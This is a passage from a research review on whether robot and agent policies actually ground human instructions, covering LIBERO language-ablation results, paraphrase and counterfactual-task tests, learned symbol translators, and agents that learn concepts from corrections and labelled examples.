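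To measure how this affects success, Xu and Wu ran three policies on 120 simulated tasks, using instructions that a language model wrote to fixed patterns. The participants' own sentences showed which patterns people use, but were not used as test instructions. π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time when the instructions spelled out every step and named every object. Its success rate fell by 3 percentage points when they identified things by features of the scene, such as "the bin on the left", and by 4.5 when they described the desired result instead of the action. It fell by 11 points when they left out what an object or destination was, and by 15 when they gave only an intention, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour.

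Combining steps lowered the policy's score even when the instruction left nothing out. Compared with a full list of steps for the same tasks, the score was 8 points lower when one clause named several objects and 10 points lower when the instruction described them as a set. Even if every word of "put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" meant the same thing to a person and the policy, the policy would still do worse than with two separate clauses. As with "make coffee" and "close the gripper", the person's vocabulary and the policy's name actions of different sizes.

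π0.5 failed 62 per cent of the time even with a complete instruction, so most of the failures had some other cause. All three policies succeeded more often when they received the same fully specified steps one at a time instead of all at once, and π0-FAST's success rate rose from 8 to almost 20 per cent. Returning the arm to its starting position between steps added another 12 percentage points for π0.5. The words were the same with or without this reset, so a policy may follow a command from a familiar position but fail at it when the arm has just finished something else.

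## Does steady success under rewording show that an agent understood the instruction?

A robot that does equally well however a request is worded may understand every wording, or it may be ignoring the words. Ignoring them is easy to learn if each training scene came with only one task. Suppose the playroom robot trained in one room with only a ball, which it was always told to fetch, and another with only a toy box, which it was always told to close. The robot can get both tasks right from the camera image alone. If it learns to do that, it will pass any paraphrase test in those rooms, because "shut the chest" has the same effect on it as "close the box" or a string of random letters.

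A paraphrase test checks whether two phrasings that mean the same thing to a person also mean the same thing to the agent, or A(g) = A(g′). An agent that ignores language treats all instructions alike, so it meets this condition for every pair.

### What a policy can do without the words

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a robot policy on the four main LIBERO suites (groups of tasks), one with images and instructions and the other with only images. In three suites, each arrangement of objects goes with a single task, but in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one arrangement. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three published policies that had trained with instructions, by removing the instruction at test time. The table shows success rates in per cent, with Lian and colleagues' results in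 the first two rows.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with images and instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Trained with images only | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, instruction removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, instruction removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

The results near 10 per cent on LIBERO-Goal are what guessing would produce. A policy that cannot tell which of ten tasks someone wants, and completes one per attempt, will be right at most one time in ten on average.

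Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with a limit from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the instruction ℓ and the action a reveal about each other once the image v is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. If every scene has one task and one sentence, that uncertainty is zero, so the instruction can't add any information about the action. With ten equally common tasks in a scene, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

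They conclude that a policy trained on one-task scenes cannot learn to depend on language. But this limit describes the training data, and a network may still learn a link between words and movements that it doesn't need. Without instructions, π0 lost most of its success even where the layout identified the task. It may have been using the words, or the empty input may have disrupted it. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. Given an added steering method and only a generic command such as "do something", π0 still succeeded 79 per cent of the time on Spatial and 96 per cent on Object, but 5 per cent on Goal. The steering method changes how the policy behaves, so the comparison with plain π0 is loose.

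Larger and more varied collections of demonstrations have a milder version of the problem. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the image-only policy of Lian and colleagues succeeded 45 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent with instructions. When they trained on recordings of real robots, the error in predicting movements was 0.13 for the image-only policy and 0.08 for the full policy. They call these errors comparable, but the first is about 60 per cent higher, so the instructions carried some information there. In SIMPLER's unfamiliar-looking scenes, the image-only policy hardly ever succeeded.

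LangForce, their remedy, changes the training objective. It adds a bonus of

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The first term is high if someone could guess the instruction from the image and the robot's movements, and the second is high if they could guess it from the image alone. The policy earns the bonus only for movements that reflect something in the instruction that the image doesn't reveal. Average success on four SIMPLER tasks rose from 55 to 67 per cent.

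### Blank, nonsensical and replaced instructions

Two extensions of LIBERO from 2025 brought the problem to wide attention. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot arm made almost the same movements as before. When they gave the original instruction but removed the bottle of dressing, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup.

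These illustrations come from a suite where the layout identifies the task. In the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues found that policies' performance nearly collapsed when the task changed slightly, and they call the apparent stability under rewording "illusory robustness". Their introduction, however, reports severe sensitivity to even minimal paraphrasing. Results varied across policies and suites, so each description could be true of some of them, but neither is true of all.

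In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. They then named a different object in the same scene and changed the success check to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually kept fetching the original object. When told to pick up the butter, for example, it picked up the alphabet soup.

They also report that blank instructions seriously hurt performance only in the suite of long tasks. Fang and colleagues found the reverse with the same model, which kept 85 per cent on the long tasks and collapsed on Goal. Fang and colleagues' result is more credible, because Lian and colleagues found the same pattern independently and the number of tasks per scene explains it.

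### One benchmark, two descriptions

In their 2025 abstract, Fei and colleagues call robot policies "largely insensitive to language variations". Watts and Cui, citing the same benchmark, report losses of 14 to 50 percentage points when instructions change. Both descriptions rest on the same results for ten policies, which lost an average of 25.3 points. A version of OpenVLA-OFT lost 14.0 points, and the original OpenVLA lost 49.7.

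That average looks small only beside the effects of the other disturbances in the study. Moving the camera lowered success by about 62 points on average, and of the seven kinds of change, only new backgrounds lowered it less than new wording did. A user whose robot fails 25 more times in every 100 attempts would not call it insensitive to wording. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the claim out of the abstract when they published *LIBERO-Plus* at a computer vision conference.

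The averages also combine suites where a policy needs the instruction with suites where it doesn't. OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6 points overall, which could mean no loss on three of four equally large suites and a loss of about 62 points on the fourth. The true split is probably less extreme, but results with translated instructions show how uneven it can be. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT with LIBERO's instructions in nine other languages. Success fell from 98 per cent to between 6 and 15 per cent on Goal, and to between 49 and 64 per cent on Spatial.

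Those Spatial scores are lower than the 83 per cent that Fang and colleagues measured with no instruction. Foreign text apparently disrupted the robot's movements more than the lack of an instruction did, in a suite where the robot could succeed without one. A fall in success therefore doesn't show that a policy had understood the original wording, any more than steady success does.

Some of the rewordings in LIBERO-Plus are also poor paraphrases. One turns "push the plate to the front of the stove" into an order to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". The new sentence no longer mentions the front of the stove, so a person might well push the plate to the wrong place. Part of the average loss may come from sentences like this.

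### From paraphrase to random words

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested four changes to the instruction on 28 simulated tasks, 16 for one robot arm and 12 for two arms. They paraphrased the instruction, removed it, replaced it with the instruction for another task, or replaced it with random English words. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy that they trained from scratch on the benchmark's demonstrations.

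None of the four changes had much effect on ACT. Paraphrases, for instance, changed its success by less than 1 per cent. Morgan and colleagues suggest that ACT ignores the instruction, which is the most likely explanation because it works as well with random words as with the right ones. It still did better than π0.5 with the original instructions, succeeding in 29 per cent of one-arm attempts and 45 per cent of two-arm attempts, compared with 21 and 13 per cent. A buyer who looked only at success rates and robustness to paraphrase would therefore choose ACT, even though it probably ignores the instruction.

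For π0.5 with two arms, paraphrases lowered success the least, followed by no instruction, another task's instruction and random words. The size of the losses is less clear, because Morgan and colleagues put the loss from paraphrases at 24.0 per cent in one passage and 63.6 per cent in another. They describe the larger figure as relative to normal success across all tasks. The smaller one can't be a loss in percentage points across all tasks, because normal success averaged only 12.6 per cent. It may be a loss in percentage points on only the tasks in their chart of results, where the policy normally succeeded at least 10 per cent of the time. Neither figure is safe to compare with losses on other benchmarks.

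A fall in success doesn't mean the same thing for all four changes, though Morgan and colleagues treat them as increasingly severe corruption of the same input. A robot should still succeed when its instruction is paraphrased. But if it is given another task's instruction, it should stop doing the original task, so ACT's steady success in that case is a fault. Success rates alone can't show whether π0.5 tried to do the other task or was confused. Confusion is a real possibility, because π0.5 did even worse with random words, which gave it no other task to attempt.

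### A test with two halves

To tell whether an agent understood an instruction or ignored it, a tester must first reword the instruction without changing its meaning, then give one with a different meaning in the same scene.

| Change to the instruction | Robot does the same task as before | Robot does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in new words | Correct | The new wording misled or disrupted it |
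| New meaning in the same scene | It ignored the change | Correct, if it does the newly requested task |

A robot that ignores language passes the first half of the test and fails the second. A robot that reacts to every change of wording without understanding it may stop doing the old task in the second half, but it won't reliably do the new one. The tester therefore has to record what the robot did as well as whether it failed. The robot must also be able to perform the new task, because otherwise a failure may reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of understanding.

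Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test whether a robot changes what it does when the instruction asks for a different task. It gives new, feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO layouts and records whether the robot does the new task or the one it learned in that layout. OpenVLA-OFT did the new task 0.4 per cent of the time and the old one 79 per cent. For π0.5, the figures were 13 and 61 per cent.

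Some of the new tasks involve objects that the policies never handled in fine-tuning, so lack of skill could explain part of the failure. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the object of the old task from one set of scenes and left the instructions alone. Average success across three policies doubled from 20 to 40 per cent, so the familiar object had been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do. (A robot choosing blindly would also find the right object more often with one fewer to choose from, which may account for some of the gain.)

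They also tried to strengthen the influence of language without retraining the policy. Their method predicts one movement from the image and instruction and another from the image alone, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_image + ω · (a_both − a_image)

With ω = 1, this is the policy's usual movement, and a larger ω gives the instruction more weight. The method can't help much if the instruction barely affects the movement to begin with. Its simplest form raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on the new tasks from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. A version with a separately trained image-only policy raised π0.5's success from 13 to 22 per cent, though π0.5 still did the old task 36 per cent of the time.

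One policy can follow instructions in some scenes and ignore them in others. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, swapped instructions in LIBERO scenes where only the instruction identifies the task and in scenes where the layout identifies it. OpenVLA-OFT did the requested task 97 per cent of the time in the first kind of scene and never in the second. A single policy trained on both kinds scored 98 and 0 per cent. π0.5 was less consistent in the second kind, where it did the requested task 28 per cent of the time, the scene's usual task 30 per cent and neither 42 per cent.

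Xie and Alanwar also tried the reverse. They added a visual tag identifying the task to every training image, although the policy could already identify the task from the instruction. The policy never learned to use the tag. This suggests that a policy doesn't learn to use whichever source of information it doesn't need, and that vision has no special advantage. This was one experiment on one family of tasks, but its result agrees with those on LIBERO-Goal.

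Few published tests include both paraphrases and changed tasks in the same scene. LIBERO-PRO has both, but some of its changed tasks also bring in new objects. Fei and colleagues tested both, but they changed the goals only in a side study, and LIBERO-Plus itself contains only rewordings. Colosseum V2 changes the instruction in both ways but reports only the effect on success. LIBERO-CF and the swaps by Xie and Alanwar only change the task. LIBERO-Para contains only paraphrases, but it uses the shared scene of LIBERO-Goal, where a policy that ignored language would score about 10 per cent. Policies score much higher than that, which shows that they use the words.

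A robot can pass both halves and still use a word differently from the person instructing it. For example, the playroom robot that counts orange as red would pass both in any room without an orange ball.

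## Can instructions be translated into the agent's own symbols?

An agent may not need to learn every phrasing people use if a separate program translates each request into a small set of symbols that the agent works with. The rules that rewrote "dish" as "plate" for the robot policy π0 were a mild version of this, because they translated English into English. More thorough versions translate requests into a vocabulary that only the agent uses.

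Let T(w) be the symbol, or combination of symbols, that the translator gives for a person's word w. The person and the agent no longer have to ground w in the same way. They need A(T(w)) = H(w), which means the agent links the translation to the same situations that the person links to w. This can fail because the translator chooses the wrong symbols, or because no combination of the agent's symbols matches those situations.

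### A language learned from changes

In *Natural Language Instruction-following with Task-related Language Development and Translation*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested TALAR, an early system of this type, in a simulated world with five coloured balls. Each of the 80 tasks is to push one ball in front of, behind, or to the left or right of another.

Training starts from 100,000 examples, each containing the positions of the balls at two moments and an English sentence describing the change. A network called the generator takes both sets of positions and produces a message. With the usual settings, two parts of the generator each output one of five symbols and four other parts each output 1 or 0, which allows 5² × 2⁴ = 400 different messages. No part has a meaning assigned in advance, but the symbols can come to stand for objects, and the 1s and 0s can come to show whether some relation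 holds.

The messages get their meaning from a referential game, in which a sender has to describe something well enough for a receiver to identify it. In TALAR's version, the receiver gets the generator's message and the opening words of the English sentence, and predicts the next word. After "Push the", the receiver needs the message to tell whether the next word is "red" or "green". Training adjusts both the generator and the receiver to make these predictions more accurate, so the generator learns to encode whatever helps predict the describer's words.

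The generator can't be used for a new request, because the change that the person wants hasn't happened yet. Pang and colleagues therefore train a translator that reads only the sentence, using the language model BERT, to produce the message that the generator gave for the matching change. Finally, they keep the translator fixed and train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy receives the translated message and the positions of the balls but never the sentence, and a program rewards it for moving the right ball towards the right place.

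Pang and colleagues wrote 18 sentence patterns for each task and used nine in training. The table shows success rates in per cent. The figures for unseen patterns come from an earlier version of the work, *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (2023), which trained the generator and translator somewhat differently.

| Agent | Trained and tested on one pattern | Trained and tested on nine patterns | Trained on nine, tested on nine others |
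|---|---|---|---|
| TALAR | 100 | 99.9 | 78.3 |
| Separate code for every sentence | 98.2 | 86.5 | 47.6 |
| BERT, reduced to ones and zeros | 82.0 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| BERT, continuous values | 95.3 | 60.7 | 54.0 |

Both versions report that TALAR raised success by 13.4 per cent. This figure is in percentage points and concerns sentences that the agents had trained on, since it matches the difference between 99.9 and 86.5. The comparison agent gave every sentence its own code and had to learn each one from scratch, much like the agent that received numbers in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. More patterns made little difference to TALAR but hurt all three alternatives.

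On unseen patterns, TALAR led the best alternative by 14 points, but its own success rate fell by 22 points. The new patterns were also fairly mild. For example, "Push the red ball in front of the blue ball" became "Move the red ball in front of the blue ball", and no sentence used a different word for a ball or a colour. The test therefore left out new names for objects, which hurt robot policies most on LIBERO-Para. The agent with separate codes still succeeded 48 per cent of the time on unseen patterns, although it could have learned little or nothing about their codes, so many of the tasks were probably achievable without understanding the request. BERT is also a small, old model, and a current language model would probably sort these sentences into 80 tasks with few errors.

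Pang and colleagues also tested TALAR in a simulated kitchen with six tasks, such as opening the microwave, and 50 sentences per task written by ChatGPT. They report a gain of 63.2 per cent but don't name the baseline. In another kitchen test, they replaced the learned messages with a plain label for each task, and the agent learned about as fast and did about as well. TALAR's advantage therefore seems to come more from sorting sentences into a few known tasks before the policy acts than from any special property of the learned symbols.

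People can't easily read those symbols either. In the earlier version, one of the generator's yes-or-no outputs was mostly on when the destination was the blue ball, and another was mostly on when it was the purple ball, but a third had no clear pattern. Someone checking a translation before the robot moved would have struggled to spot a mistake.

### Directions through a maze

A learner's symbols may divide the world in a way that no description suggested. *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024) presented STAR, an algorithm that learns to solve long tasks with three policies. The top policy picks a region to reach, the middle one picks a nearby target on the way there, and the bottom one moves the robot's legs. STAR also learns how to divide the space into regions during training.

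The system groups positions by what the robot can reach from them. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis* (2023) gives the condition for an earlier system. If the robot starts anywhere in region G and heads for region G′ for k steps, the places where it can end up should all lie inside G′ or all lie outside it. If the robot reaches G′ from one half of G but hits a wall from the other half, G needs to be divided.

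Ma, Nguyen and Xu (2025), in *Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions*, tested whether language models can turn a person's directions into a sequence of such regions. They used two simulated worlds with a four-legged robot. In Ant Maze, the robot goes right along a corridor, up past a wall and back left to the goal. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a pit and cross over it. For each world, they took four divisions that STAR had produced at different stages of training. Division I is the starting point and has very few regions. Division II comes from before the robot had learned much, and Division III from when its performance began to improve. Division IV comes from the end of training and has 23 regions in Ant Maze and 25 in Ant Fall.

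The prompt gave the model the robot's region, the goal region, a list of which regions touch, a map made of region numbers, and the person's directions. The model had to reply with the regions in order. For example, if the person says to go east, north and then west in Division II of Ant Maze, a correct reply is 5, 11, 2, 3, 4.

Ma and colleagues scored each reply with Google-BLEU, a measure from machine translation, based on its overlap with sequences that experts had written. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the measure lists every run of one to four consecutive items in both sequences. It then calculates the share of the reply's runs that match the reference and the share of the reference's runs that appear in the reply, and takes the lower figure. If a model replied 5, 11, 12, 3, 4 instead, six of the 14 runs in each sequence would match, giving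 a score of 6/14, or 0.43. The same mistake in the middle of a 12-region route would score 0.76. Scores for coarse and fine divisions are therefore not strictly comparable, and neither shows whether the robot would have reached the goal.

The table gives average scores over four runs, with one fixed set of directions for each world.

| World and division | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok |
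|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze, I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant Maze, II | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Ant Maze, III | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Ant Maze, IV | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Ant Fall, I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant Fall, II | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Ant Fall, III | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ant Fall, IV | 0.86 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 |

In Ant Maze, Claude 3.7's score fell from 1 to 0.34 as the number of regions increased, while o3-mini's fell only to 0.87. Claude's 0.34 contradicts Ma and colleagues' statement that all the models scored above 0.5. They also call o3-mini the best of the four, although Grok's average is slightly higher. Each score comes from four runs, so small differences between models mean little.

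More regions did not always make translation harder. In Ant Fall, every model did worse on Division II than on Division IV. To find out why, Ma and colleagues tested o3-mini on 11 rewordings of the directions, with ten runs of each. They suggest that Division II was confusing on the part of the route before the block because it had one big region on the left and several small ones on the right. "East" from the big region could lead to any of the small ones. Scores for this part recovered in Division III, which split the left side too. For the part after the block, scores stayed low in Divisions II, III and IV. Pushing the block into the pit opens a new route, which the model failed to take into account.

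### Directions written for a different map

Ma and colleagues then asked 11 participants, mostly researchers in their laboratory who didn't know how STAR works, to describe the route in their own words. They showed the participants each division and asked them to make their directions fit it. For a fine division, one participant's directions included "Move right across three regions, then move up across five regions". With o3-mini as the translator, scores were close to 1 for Division I of Ant Maze, then fell and varied more between participants as the number of regions grew.

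The last experiment tested directions on maps divided differently from the ones they were written for. Directions written for the finest division, with 23 regions, got only moderate scores on their own map and very high scores on the simplest one. If the model worked out how the words relate to the regions, they should have done best on their own map. On the two maps in between, they scored at least as high as the directions written for those maps. Directions for the simplest division did worse on finer maps than on their own, but apparently still did better there than the directions written for the finer maps, though the passage that reports this is hard to follow. Three participants had mentioned regions explicitly, and their directions did not consistently do better on a matching map.

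The experiment can't establish Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on surface patterns and don't make proper use of the agent's regions, though it may be true. All the directions for a world describe the same route, so directions for the "wrong" map are still correct. The prompt also states the start, the goal and which regions touch, so a model could find the route through Ant Maze without reading the directions. The LIBERO suites where the layout identifies the task have the same weakness. Asking the robot to stop at the first corner, or removing the directions, would show how much the words contributed.

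The experiment provides little evidence about how robots perform in use, because Ma and colleagues scored the sequences but never had the robot walk them. The models also date from 2025, so the scores may not reflect what current models can do. Ma and colleagues expect vision-language-action models to overcome the lack of grounding, but the trouble those models have with "hot plate" is some reason to doubt this.

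### An English customer and an Italian waiter

Both of these translators start with described examples or a labelled map. In *Vocabulary Alignment in Openly Specified Interactions*, Chocron and Schorlemmer (2017) studied two software agents that have neither. The agents can't point at things or discuss what words mean. Each knows only the rules of their shared task, expressed in its own vocabulary.

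In the main example, a customer who speaks English orders from a waiter who speaks Italian. Under the rules, for instance, the customer names a drink directly after the waiter asks for the order, and a glass size directly after the waiter asks for the size. Each agent can therefore learn the other's words by checking whether a possible meaning is allowed at that point in the conversation.

For every foreign word v, the waiter keeps a weight ω(v, u) for each of its own words u, which shows how confident it is that v means u. The weights for v add up to 1. When the customer says v, the waiter takes it to mean the allowed word with the highest weight, choosing at random if there is a tie. It then updates the weight of that word and of every word with an equal or higher weight:

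ω(v, u) becomes ω(v, u) × 1.3 if the rules allow u at this point

ω(v, u) becomes ω(v, u) × 0.7 if they don't

It then divides all the weights for v by their total so that they add up to 1 again. The value of 0.3 that it adds or subtracts worked best in a preliminary test.

Suppose the waiter has seven words and has never heard "beer", so each word starts with a weight of 1/7, or 0.143. It asks for the order and the customer says "beer". If the rules allow only *birra*, *vino* or *acqua* at this point, the weights of these three rise to 0.186 and those of the other four fall to 0.100. The weights now add up to 0.957, and dividing by this total gives each drink 0.194 and each of the other words 0.104. The waiter now favours the three drinks over the other words, but equally, so it can't yet tell which one "beer" means. If the same thing happens in the next conversation, each drink rises to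 0.215.

In the published example, the words for a pint and a half pint follow the same rules, so the waiter can't learn which is which from any number of conversations under those rules. It might bring the wrong glass every time without either agent noticing anything odd in the conversation. An agent that has swapped "left" and "right" can go undetected for the same reason. To tell the drinks apart, the waiter needs rules that treat them differently, perhaps from another task.

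An early wrong guess can also make a later correct one look impossible. Suppose the waiter took "water" to mean *vino*, and its rules forbid ordering wine and beer together. When the customer adds "beer", the correct translation, *birra*, breaks that rule. A second version of the method checks which rule was broken and lowers the weights of both translations. The more confident the waiter is in one, the more it lowers the weight of the other.

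Chocron and Schorlemmer tested both versions on randomly generated tasks with ten words. The table shows how many conversations the agents needed to reach an F-score of 0.8, or about eight of the ten words translated correctly.

| Rules in each task | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple version | not within 200 | 187 | 101 | 47 |
| Version that looks at the broken rule | 139 | 87 | 57 | 33 |

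Agents learn faster from stricter tasks because these rule out more wrong meanings. Even so, needing 33 conversations to learn eight words would frustrate a human customer. The method can also correct mistakes in an existing dictionary, which is a more realistic use. It was too slow to test properly with 80 words because each agent has to check at every turn which messages the rules still allow.

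### What the translators need in common with people

Chocron and Schorlemmer assume that the two agents' rules allow exactly the same conversations once translated, that both agents always follow those rules, and that every word has exactly one counterpart in the other vocabulary. People's vocabularies often don't meet the last condition. For example, someone who distinguishes navy from sky blue has two words where the model GLM4.1V has one. People also break the rules of a conversation, for example by saying things in a different order, and an agent using this method would take that as evidence about what their words mean.

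TALAR doesn't require a one-to-one match, but it does require thousands of changes that somebody has described. Like imitation learning, it picks up the describer's usage. Nothing in training leads the generator to encode anything that the descriptions never mention. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of examples makes the method unsuitable for open settings, where requests may differ greatly from those in the data.

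In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) took techniques for translating between human languages without paired sentences and applied them to languages that agents had developed in referential games. The agents' messages were easier to translate when the games covered a wider variety of meanings. Such a translator relies on patterns in how each language is used, so both languages probably still need to cover much the same subjects.

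A language model can translate instructions into STAR's regions without examples, and when STAR redraws the regions, a new map in the prompt is enough. This works only because the regions are places, so a program can draw them using rows, columns and walls, which the model can already interpret. There is no such map for TALAR's third output, whose meaning is unexplained.

A perfect translator would still be limited to the agent's symbols. If the first corner of the maze lies in the middle of a region, no sequence of regions means "stop at the corner". If none of the playroom robot's symbols depends on who owns a ball, "the dog's ball" has no translation either, and the robot has to learn a new concept, perhaps from the person asking.

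## Can an agent learn what a person means through interaction?

People can teach an agent what they mean by correcting its mistakes, labelling examples of a new concept, or acting where the agent can watch them. Simulated agents have learned in all of these ways, but each method relies on words or concepts that the person and the agent already share. Several of the experiments also replace the person with a program, so they don't test how well an agent learns when its teacher misspeaks or gets bored.

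### "Actually, the blue"

Röder and Eppe trained a simulated robot arm to use corrections. Two or three objects lie on a table. A program acts as the instructor, giving a templated instruction such as "reach the red cuboid" and detecting contact with the wrong object. Half the training episodes include a correction, such as "actually, the blue". The program adds these words to the end of the original instruction, and the policy receives the longer text from then on.

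After a correction, the robot has to work out how much of the original instruction still applies. Suppose a table holds a red cube, a green cube and a green cuboid. The person says "grasp the cube", the robot reaches for the red one, and the person says "actually, the green". The robot must keep "grasp" and "cube" from the first instruction, or it may pick up the green cuboid.

Röder and Eppe tested reaching and pushing, and left out tasks that were too hard for their learning algorithm. They plot success rates for all episodes and for corrected episodes alone but don't report the numbers, so it is hard to tell exactly how much lower the success rate was when the agent needed a correction. Corrections with a negation, such as "no, not the red", were slightly harder to learn than those that named the right object. An agent that could follow only uncorrected instructions would succeed in about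 half of the episodes. When the task was to push one of three objects, the agent needed millions of steps to exceed that rate.

With only two objects, the agent can respond to any correction by switching to the other one, even if it doesn't understand "blue". The tests with three objects are therefore better evidence that it used the words in the correction.

A correction can get the robot to the right object without teaching it anything lasting. In one example, the instructor asks for the "azure" cuboid, the robot guesses wrongly, and the instructor says "actually, the blue cuboid". This works because the robot already knows "blue". But once training has ended, the robot doesn't learn to link "azure" to blue objects, so the person may have to make the same correction again. A correction can also fail if it repeats the word the robot misread, as "no, the red one" would with the playroom robot.

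The simulated instructor also detects mistakes with the function that determines the reward, so the robot never encounters objections to behavior that its training rewarded. Such objections would arise if a person and the robot meant different things by the same words.

### Why people need symbols

To remember what "azure" means, the robot needs somewhere to store the word and its meaning. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that agents should keep a vocabulary of human concepts for dealing with people, even if they use something else to make their own decisions. One alternative is for people to learn to read the agent's internal representations, but the researchers consider this a poor way to design the future. The other is for people and agents to exchange raw material such as images, videos and recorded movements.

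Some systems learn people's preferences by asking them to choose between pairs of raw recordings. This can work, but someone who wants a robot to stay out of the storage room might have to judge many pairs, which also differ in speed, route and other ways, when they could explain the rule in one sentence. Kambhampati and colleagues think this mental effort would become intolerable in complex tasks.

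They also argue that the symbols should come from people. An agent may invent its own symbols to plan more efficiently, but there is little reason to expect them to match human concepts. TALAR's results support this, since one part of its learned messages had no clear meaning.

The argument is strongest for rules that people can put into words. It is weaker for skills such as judging how hard to push a sticking door, which people often find easier to show than describe. Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols to supplement demonstrations and pictures, not replace them. They report no measurements of the mental effort.

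### Staying out of the storage area

PRESCA, the system in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, uses pictures to add a missing symbol to the shared vocabulary. The paper tests it in a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where the agent has to deliver a ladder. The agent can build one from planks, or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the agent has no symbol for that area.

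PRESCA learns the symbol by showing the user images of the game and asking whether each one shows the agent in the storage area. If the images were chosen at random and the agent were in the storage area in 2 per cent of them, finding 100 positive examples would take about 5,000 questions.

PRESCA can use a causal link to ask the person fewer questions. For example, the agent can pick up the broken ladder only in the storage area, and PRESCA already has a reliable detector for whether the agent is holding the ladder. It lets the agent wander until this detector switches from "no" to "yes". The agent must have been in the storage area just before the switch, so PRESCA gets a positive example of being in the storage area without asking the person.

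From there, the agent takes short random walks. It will usually still be in the storage area a few steps later, so these walks give the user more examples to label that are probably positive. Random images supply examples that are probably negative. Once PRESCA has 100 positive and 200 negative examples, it trains a classifier on them. It then trains the agent with a large penalty for entering any state that the classifier labels as the storage area.

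The link is less direct if PRESCA can detect only that the agent has a working ladder, since the agent could have made it from planks. PRESCA then has to learn "has a broken ladder" first. To ask fewer questions about such intermediate concepts, it has the user draw boxes around the relevant part of a few images, then automatically labels other images by whether they contain something similar. The table shows how much the simulated user had to do.

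| Concept known at the start | Yes-or-no questions | Boxes drawn | Questions if nobody draws boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the broken ladder | 303 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Has a working ladder | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder is at its destination | 382 | 30 | 689 |

In every case, the trained agent delivered the ladder on all ten maps without entering the storage area. An agent trained on the original reward, which favoured the route through the storage area, entered it every time.

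The results show how many questions the boxes save, but not how many the causal links save, because no version of the system had to find its examples at random. The simulated user always answered correctly and knew how the concepts depended on each other, while a real user might not know that the only broken ladder is in the storage area.

PRESCA keeps each new concept for later users, so they don't have to teach it again. They also inherit the first user's decisions about what the concept covers, such as whether the doorway counts as part of the storage area.

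### Learning the names of truck parts

In PRESCA, a person can explain a new concept only by labelling images and describing causal links. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) studies an agent that learns through conversation with a teacher while building simulated toy trucks. The agent starts with no concepts of the parts or truck types. For example, the teacher asks for a dump truck, and the table holds the right parts and others that would fit but break a rule.

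When the agent makes a mistake, the teacher interrupts and asks what it was trying to do. The agent's answer, such as "I meant to join this quad cabin", shows whether it misidentified the part or did not know a rule. If it misidentified the part, the teacher corrects the name. Otherwise, the teacher states the rule that the agent broke, such as that the coloured parts of a dump truck must not be yellow.

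The study compared four agents, one of which shared no names for parts with the teacher. When this agent couldn't find a part it needed, it could only report that, not ask "Is there a dumper?", and the teacher then demonstrated a correct join. When the teacher interrupted it for joining the wrong parts, it could infer that it had misidentified at least one of the two, but often couldn't tell which.

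The other three agents shared the teacher's names for parts. One learned only names, another also remembered individual corrections, and the third could use general rules that the teacher stated.

Each agent worked through 30 series of 40 assembly tasks, and Park and colleagues counted its errors, such as using a forbidden part or failing to find a needed one. The agent without shared names made substantially more errors than the rest and was slower to learn to recognise parts. Park and colleagues plot the difference in errors but do not quantify it.

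The fairest comparison is between the two agents that remembered individual corrections, one with shared names and one without. These agents still differed in several ways, because shared names let the agent learn from labelled examples, ask for a particular part and understand a definition such as "a dump truck is a truck with a dumper". The study shows that these abilities help in combination, but not how much each contributes.

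Among the agents with shared names, remembering individual corrections gave no reliable advantage, while general rules reduced errors. All three recognised parts about equally well, so the benefit of rules came from better planning. Rules helped more because they apply to more situations. An agent that remembers individual corrections might record that it should not put a blue quad cabin on a dump truck when a red cabin of another type is available, a situation that may never recur. The rule about yellow applies to every coloured part that could go into a dump truck.

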